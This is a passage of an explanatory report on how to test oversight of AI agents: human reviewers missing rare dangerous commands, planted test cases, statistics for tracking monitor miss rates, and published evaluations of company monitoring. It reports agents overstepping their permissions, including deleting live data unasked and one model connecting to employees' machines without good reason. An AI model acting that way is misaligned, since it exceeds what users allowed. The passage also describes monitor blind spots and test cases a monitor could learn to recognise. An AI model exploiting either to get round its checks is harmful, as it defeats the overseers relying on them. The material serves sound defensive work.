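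The decline could come from lower sensitivity (*d′*) or a higher criterion. Suppose that early in a session testers rejected 3% of harmless prompts, as users in general do. Their *d′* would be about 0.9. If they still rejected 3% later, the drop in detection would mean that *d′* had fallen to about 0.2. But if they rejected only 0.5% by then, *d′* would be unchanged and the whole decline would come from their criterion. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how often testers rejected harmless prompts at each stage.

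Rarity alone is unlikely to explain the testers' 86% miss rate, because people missed only about 30% of rare targets in the laboratory searches. Those participants only had to search, while the testers were trying to finish coding work that the prompts interrupted. Developers also have other work to finish, but dedicated reviewers don't, so the 13.6% detection rate may be too pessimistic for a review team.

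Other features of the trial could have made people look worse or better than they are in normal use. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. They also lacked a real user's knowledge of the project. That knowledge matters in cases like those of Ji and colleagues, where auto mode had no information about who owned what. The classifier is much better suited to commands whose danger is clear from their text.

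Anthropic was also testing its own product just before making it the default for many customers, and it chose the commands and the comparison. Even so, the gap of 75 percentage points is too large to be chance. The trial is strong evidence that people busy with other work rarely stop an obviously dangerous command, but weaker evidence about how they would compare with the classifier on ambiguous commands.

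### Fewer prompts and better decisions

The decline over a session suggests asking people less often, but that would not be enough by itself, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session. Fewer prompts would also give people more time for each decision, so each prompt could contain more information. In the workflow experiment described at the start, the most informative prompt more than halved the number of unsafe approvals.

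The most direct way to reduce prompts is to let a classifier answer most of them. Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the trial, but users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The sample also includes only flagged sessions from accounts that agreed to share data, so these rates don't measure how common harm is in either mode.

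For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. This makes sense if such reviews are rare and deliberate, but the trial suggests that they will add little protection if users have already answered dozens of prompts that afternoon.

Reviewing plans replaces many small decisions with one larger one, made before the user is absorbed in the work. The 39% rejection rate shows that people are willing to reject plans, but not that they notice harm. A plan to "clean up old branches" may look fine and still lead to the deletion of other people's work. Plan review would be more useful if each plan listed the systems and files that the agent may change. The monitor could then check every command against that list, which would be a clearer record of consent than scattered remarks in a conversation.

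Adding a second reviewer is expensive and may not help much. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which double reading reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it did not. Two people who expect harm to be rare tend to miss the same targets. The paper also lists several attempts to make people search more thoroughly that did not remove the effect, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of an image they had not looked at.

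### Making harm seem less rare

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes in 2007, and only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare targets. As Chen and Howe describe the method, people searched 1,000 images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, and received no feedback on them. Ten bursts of 40 images were spread among these. Half the images in the bursts contained a target, and people learned whether they were right. They then missed rare targets at no higher a rate than frequent ones, but they also raised more false alarms, so sensitivity stayed about the same. Two later studies, one of cytologists and one of baggage screeners, found that bursts improved sensitivity too. The effect wears off within a few dozen images.

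Becker and colleagues instead spread 50 extra displays, which always contained a target and came with feedback, among 250 ordinary ones, 10% of which contained a target. This improved detection of the ordinary targets about as much as a single burst did, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with eye tracking, detection rose from 68% to 76%. Participants looked more quickly at items that resembled the targets in the extra displays, but they did not examine more items or become less strict about what counted as a target.

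The benefit was narrow, because when people searched for both a T and an O but the extra cases contained only one of them, they did not get better at detecting the other. Similarly, a reviewer who keeps seeing planted deletions may get better at spotting deletions but not leaked passwords. The planted cases should therefore cover many kinds of harm and change over time.

Chen and Howe, motivated by breast cancer screening, tested a much larger increase in prevalence. They added enough known targets to raise it from 4% to 44% and told participants why. To keep the workload equal, only one person initially viewed each ordinary image, instead of two. In both experiments, participants became more willing to report a target, but the results gave no convincing evidence that sensitivity was better than with two readers. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

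Planted cases also take up review time. Suppose the 20 reviewers from the earlier example, who can read 1,000 alerts a day, want half of what they read to be harmful. They would have to read about 440 planted cases and only the top 560 real alerts, which contain 62 harmful actions instead of the 69 in the top 1,000. Without a correction key, Fleck and Mitroff measured miss rates of 19% when a tenth of displays contained a target and 10% when half did. At those rates, the reviewers would find about 56 real harmful actions with or without planted cases.

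Replacing real alerts with planted cases is a worse trade if the monitor cannot rank its alerts. With auto mode's 2% precision, 1,000 randomly chosen alerts contain about 20 harmful actions, and reviewers who miss 31% of them find 14. If the reviewers gave half of their reviews to planted cases, they would see ten real harmful actions and find nine. Using fewer planted cases makes more sense, and ranking the alerts first lets the planted cases replace those least likely to be harmful.

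The balanced feedback that Epping and colleagues gave their labellers also reduced misses but increased false alarms, a trade-off that may be worthwhile when a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Some researchers have gone further by falsely telling people that they had missed targets. Lyu and colleagues note that this raised both detection and false alarms, but they question whether it is ethical and whether it would keep working once people learned that the feedback was unreliable.

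### Asking which item looks most harmful

Another remedy is to remove the option of answering "nothing here," so that people can't give that answer by reflex. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not a target was present. Across three experiments with about 40 adults each, the prevalence effect was strong under normal instructions and undetectable under these.

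However, the method always selects something, even when everything is harmless. Gillies and Kosovicheva, in *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*, therefore tested whether the benefit carries over to yes-or-no decisions. Becker and colleagues report that when people first picked the most similar item and then decided whether it was a target, the prevalence effect returned in the second decision.

A review team could give the second decision to someone else. Suppose reviewers divide the day's top 1,000 alerts at random into 200 groups of five and pick the most suspicious action in each. About 60 groups contain at least one harmful action, so perfect picking would pass on 60 of the 69 harmful actions. A second reviewer would then judge 200 actions, 30% of them harmful instead of 7%, and by the laboratory results should miss fewer of the harmful ones. The other nine would be lost because they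 shared a group with another harmful action, so the operator would need a way to pass on two actions from the same group. The method suits actions that have already run, since an agent waiting for permission can't wait for four other actions to fill the group. None of these studies tested it on agent actions, but an operator could easily compare it with ordinary review by giving the same known cases to two teams, each using one of the methods.

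## Testing whether the monitor still catches harm

Operators also need to test the monitor on known harmful cases, because the counts of alerts and confirmed harm they see every day don't measure how much harm it misses.

### What a fall in alerts can mean

Suppose the example monitor raises 1,000 alerts a day, and 69 of them are about harmful actions. A month later it raises 966 alerts a day, and reviewers confirm that 35 are about harmful actions. Either the agents now take about half as many harmful actions, or the monitor misses about half of the harmful actions it used to catch.

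| | Before | Half as much harm | Half of the detection lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 966 | 966 |
| Confirmed harmful | 69 | 35 | 35 |
| Harmful actions missed | 31 | 15 | 65 |

Since 931 of the 1,000 alerts are false, the total would fall by only 7% if all harm stopped. A much larger fall, such as by half, must come mostly from fewer false alarms, perhaps because the agents do more routine work or because someone added exceptions or raised the threshold. Raising the threshold enough to halve the alerts would increase misses from 31 to 39 and reduce confirmed cases from 69 to 61. On a single day, that drop in confirmed cases could easily be chance.

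Four checks help to tell these explanations apart. The most direct is to plant known harmful cases in the stream. If harm has become rarer, the monitor still catches about 69% of the planted cases, but if it has lost half its ability to detect harm, it catches about 35%. This works only if the planted cases include the kind of harm the monitor has stopped detecting.

Random review of approved actions avoids this limitation, but it is slow. In the example, one in 32,000 approved actions is harmful before the change, and one in 15,000 is harmful after the monitor's detection rate halves. Reviewing 100,000 approved actions would find only about three harmful ones before the change and six or seven after it.

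Reviewers can also read the actions just below the threshold, as U.S. Bank did until it stopped its tests. This check is good for finding a badly placed threshold. In the example, about 1.1% of these actions are harmful, and the share would rise to about 2.4% if a higher threshold had halved the alerts. The check is not good for finding a kind of harm that the monitor has stopped recognising, because such actions score like harmless ones and mostly land far below the threshold. The harmful share just below the threshold would then fall to about 0.5%, the same as if the agents had improved.

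The fourth check is to replay a fixed set of recorded cases after every change to the monitor's model, prompt, rules or threshold. Because the cases stay the same, any difference in the results comes from the change or from randomness in the model's answers. But a replay can't detect a change in the agents' work, so an unchanged monitor will do as well as ever on last year's cases even if it misses a new kind of harm.

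The fixed set should also contain harmless actions, because the operator needs the false alarm rate to tell whether the monitor's criterion for flagging has become stricter or its ability to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones has declined.

### How many cases a test needs

Small tests leave a lot of room for chance. Anthropic's full pipeline missed 9 of 52 real cases, or 17%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate a plausible range for a proportion, is:

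(*m* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *m* is the observed miss rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 9 misses in 52 cases, the range is 9.4% to 29.7%. With four times as many cases and the same miss rate, the range would be about half as wide, from 13% to 23%.

An operator usually wants to know whether the miss rate has risen. A rise from 10% to 20% is useful to plan for because it is about what happens when a monitor stops catching one of ten equally common kinds of harm. It then misses all of that kind and still 10% of the others, or 19% in total. The next table assumes that long experience has established the 10% rate. In each row, the operator investigates if the number of misses reaches a limit, chosen so that there is less than a 5% chance of investigating if the miss rate is still 10%.

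| Planted cases | Investigate at | Chance of a needless investigation | Chance of noticing a rise to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 misses | 4% | 37% |
| 50 | 10 misses | 2% | 56% |
| 100 | 16 misses | 4% | 87% |
| 200 | 28 misses | 4% | 99% |

About 100 cases are therefore enough when the old rate is well known. If it isn't, the operator has to compare two samples that are both uncertain. For an 80% chance of noticing the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, each sample needs about:

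*n* = 7.85 × [*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) + *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)] / (*m*₂ − *m*₁)²

For miss rates of 10% and 20%, this gives 7.85 × 0.25/0.01, or about 200 cases before the change and another 200 after it. With 52 cases in each sample, the operator would notice a doubling of the miss rate less than a third of the time.

The operator needs fewer cases if the old and new versions judge the same ones, because only the cases whose verdict changed matter. Suppose that with a new prompt the monitor misses six cases it used to catch, and catches none it used to miss. If the prompt had made no difference, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%. Six such changes in 100 cases are therefore fairly good evidence that the new prompt is worse. A language model may also change its verdict on the same case with the same prompt,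 so the operator should first run the old version twice and count how many verdicts differ.

Results should be broken down by kind of harm, because the totals can hide a high miss rate for one kind. If 100 cases are divided evenly among ten kinds, a monitor that usually misses 10% has only about a 0.2% chance of missing five or more of the ten cases of a given kind. Five misses in one group would deserve a closer look even if the total were normal.

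### Charting the results

With monthly checks, a problem can go unnoticed for weeks. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is instead updated after every planted case. To watch for a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20%, the operator starts a running total at zero, adds 6 points for each miss and subtracts 1 for each catch, never letting the total fall below zero. When the total reaches 30, someone investigates.

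The points reflect how strongly each result favours the higher miss rate. A miss is twice as likely at 20% as at 10%, and the logarithm of 2 is 0.69. A catch is only slightly less likely (80% instead of 90%), and the logarithm of 8/9 is −0.12. The first number is about six times the size of the second, so a miss adds six points and a catch subtracts one. At a miss rate of 10%, the total falls by an average of 0.3 points per case and reaches 30 by chance about once in 900 cases. At 20%, it rises by an average of 0.4 points per case and reaches 30 after about 60 cases on average. An operator who plants 100 cases a month would typically notice the rise in under three weeks and, while the rate was still 10%, would investigate needlessly about once every nine months.

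It helps to mark every change of model, prompt, rule and threshold on the chart. The operator should also keep the mix of planted cases steady or chart each kind separately, because a batch of harder cases would look the same as a failing monitor.

### Testing the whole pipeline

A harmful action that the monitor flags can still go unnoticed if a later filter discards the alert or a reviewer dismisses it. Suppose an operator puts 100 planted cases into the agents' traffic and follows them to the end:

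| Stage | Cases remaining |
|---|---|
| Planted in the traffic | 100 |
| The monitor receives the case | 95 |
| The monitor flags it | 86 |
| A later filter passes it to a person | 68 |
| The reviewer escalates it | 51 |

The monitor flags 90% of the cases it receives, but the company responds to only about half of all the cases. Testing each stage separately and multiplying the results can also give the wrong answer, since a case the monitor barely flags may also be hard for reviewers to recognise. Sending the same cases through every stage avoids this problem and shows where they get lost.

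*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that outsiders could not work out such a total for either Anthropic or OpenAI. In offline monitoring, AI monitors read records of actions that a company's own agents have already taken, and people examine what the monitors flag. GovAI knew of no other companies that had published information about their offline monitoring.

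Both companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are invented records of an agent doing something harmful. Anthropic publishes how often the monitors flag these records but not how often the records reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard flagged records, so with a flag rate of 90%, reviewers could see 90% of the attacks or hardly any. OpenAI published its monitors' perfect score on employees' reports, discussed earlier, but GovAI considers that score weak evidence too.

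GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer, and the share of those that the reviewer escalates. Multiplying the three figures gives an estimate of the share of all attacks that are escalated, as in the table above. GovAI also recommends publishing the delay between an attack and its detection. Offline monitoring can't prevent an action, so detecting one a week later may be of little use. Finally, GovAI recommends making the synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones, since the other figures mean little otherwise.

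OpenAI's October 2026 account of its monitoring, which is newer than GovAI's study, describes tests on recorded incidents and audits of current traffic. These address part of the objection about employees' reports.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims about their monitoring. The first claim is that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses agents internally. The second is that they would detect a rogue deployment, and the third is that the monitors themselves can be trusted. Coverage comes first for good reason, because a test on recorded cases can't find traffic that never reaches the monitor. Trust matters because companies often build monitors from their own internal models. Apollo Research, the AI safety company behind the proposal, has announced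 a first pilot with OpenAI.

Outside reviewers have so far had less access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low, and includes an appendix on Anthropic's internal monitoring and how the company evaluates it. METR assessed that argument in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards such as monitoring. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

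Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports GovAI's point that published flag rates aren't enough to judge a pipeline. But the review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers did not run any cases through the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that no conclusions changed.

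### How realistic the test cases are

A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but doesn't help if the cases are unlike real harm. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one monitor on successful synthetic attacks and varied only the "attack policy" used to generate them. The miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%, depending on the policy.

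In the million-action example, with 100 harmful actions a day, the first figure would mean one missed action every five days and the second would mean 23 a day. A developer who tested 10,000 of only the easiest attacks could get a very precise estimate of about 0.2%, but it would be useless if real attacks resembled the hardest ones. According to AISI, how to show that synthetic attacks are representative is an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, an operator should generate cases in several ways and plan around the worst plausible result instead of the average.

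Apollo Research's re-test of Claude Code's auto mode avoided one source of false confidence by using attacks that Anthropic had never seen. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The attacks covered broad failures, data theft and threats to safety. Apollo shared one set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo tested the new version on a separate, unseen set. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

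Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This figure includes the attacks Anthropic used to make the improvements, so it may slightly overstate the gain. Applying the results from the separate set to a 12% miss rate gives about 8% (half of 12, plus 2% of 88). The improvement therefore seems real and seems to carry over to attacks the developer hasn't seen.

Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The real rate is not necessarily lower, since auto mode's classifier missed 17% of the 52 real cases of overstepping in an earlier test. Malicious attacks can be easier to recognise than a well-meaning agent that misreads what the user has allowed, so an operator needs test cases of both kinds.

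Testing with real incidents avoids some of the problems of invented cases. Before redeploying a model that had taken misaligned actions, OpenAI tested it with new safeguards in a small set of the internal environments where this had happened. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one such case, the model noticed that a resource was missing and, without a good reason, began connecting to other running machines that belonged to the employee it was working for. It also tried to connect to other employees' machines, but failed.

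Rerunning the agent on a past incident differs from replaying a fixed record, because the agent acts again and may do something new. This tests the agent and the monitor together, but makes two runs harder to compare. It also covers only incidents that somebody already noticed. An operator can turn each new incident into a test case, and should add the misses found in random reviews so that the set doesn't consist only of cases the monitor handles well.

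A perfect test score doesn't establish how often a monitor misses harm in real traffic. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended real traffic.

### Planted threats in airport screening

Airports have used planted cases for many years. In threat image projection, software adds an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a forbidden item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag's image again with the item removed.

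The planted images measure how many threats each screener detects. They also make threats less rare and give screeners feedback that they almost never get from real bags, though 3% is a modest amount for that purpose. Planting harmful actions at that rate would more than double their share of a review queue where only 2% of the alerts are correct, but would change little in a queue where 7% already are. The laboratory bursts that improved detection used a far higher share of targets.

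In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether the measurements can be trusted. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system planted an image in 2.9% of bags.

A screener's score depends partly on luck, because some images are much easier than others. Reliability is the share of the variation between screeners' scores that comes from true differences in skill. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions that affect individuals, such as compulsory retraining, researchers recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average, and ideally more than 0.9, which took 481.

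These numbers follow the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of a test that is *k* times as long as one with reliability *r*:

new reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 requires a *k* of about 3.9. In the earlier team of 20 reviewers who each read 50 alerts a day, a planting rate of 3% gives each reviewer one or two planted cases a day. The team produces 100 results in less than four days, but collecting 214 for one person takes about seven months. An operator can therefore quickly find out whether the team is missing more harm, but shouldn't punish a reviewer for a few misses. The numbers may differ for reviewers of AI agents, because reliability depends on how much people's skills vary.

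The scores also predicted performance in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real forbidden items through the checkpoint. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners detected a smaller share of items in the covert tests, 79% on average, than of planted images. So planted images can show who is better, or whether a team is improving, even when they overstate how many real threats people catch.

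Over the four years, average detection of planted images rose above 90%, and the scores became less useful for telling screeners apart. The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. They recommend replacing more images, especially the easy ones, when average detection approaches 90%. An operator of an AI monitor could use the same rule for cases planted in a review queue.

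According to Buser and colleagues, screeners who only ever see planted threat images may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that nothing was planted in it. A reviewer of agent actions could likewise start treating every dangerous command as a drill. To prevent this, the operator can give the same initial response to planted and real cases, and reveal which were planted only after the reviewer has finished investigating. Covert tests also help, and they cover parts of the process that planted images don't, such as searching bags by hand. For an AI monitor, a red team can attempt a realistic attack in an isolated copy of the system and see whether anyone responds.

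Planted cases meant to test the whole pipeline must pass through the monitor, while those meant to help reviewers can go directly into their queue. Either way, the harmful command must never run. The operator also needs a hidden record of which cases are planted. Without it, planted harm would inflate the estimated base rate, and the next version of the monitor might learn to recognise test cases instead of harm.

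### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely causes | Check to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts fall sharply | Higher threshold, new exceptions or more routine work | Replay the fixed set with old and new settings, then count the actions that bypass the monitor |
| Confirmed harm falls but alerts barely change | Less harm, or a blind spot | Plant many kinds of harm and review risky approvals at random |
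| The share of harmful actions just below the threshold rises | Threshold too high, or more harm overall | Compare detection of planted cases before and after the rise |
| The monitor passes replays but misses planted cases in live traffic | Gaps in coverage, lost context or new kinds of work | Trace each missed case through the pipeline |
| The monitor flags planted cases but few reach a response | A filter discards alerts, or reviewers dismiss them | Count planted cases after every stage |
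| Detection of planted cases approaches 100% | Cases too easy or too familiar | Test new cases that another team made in a different way |
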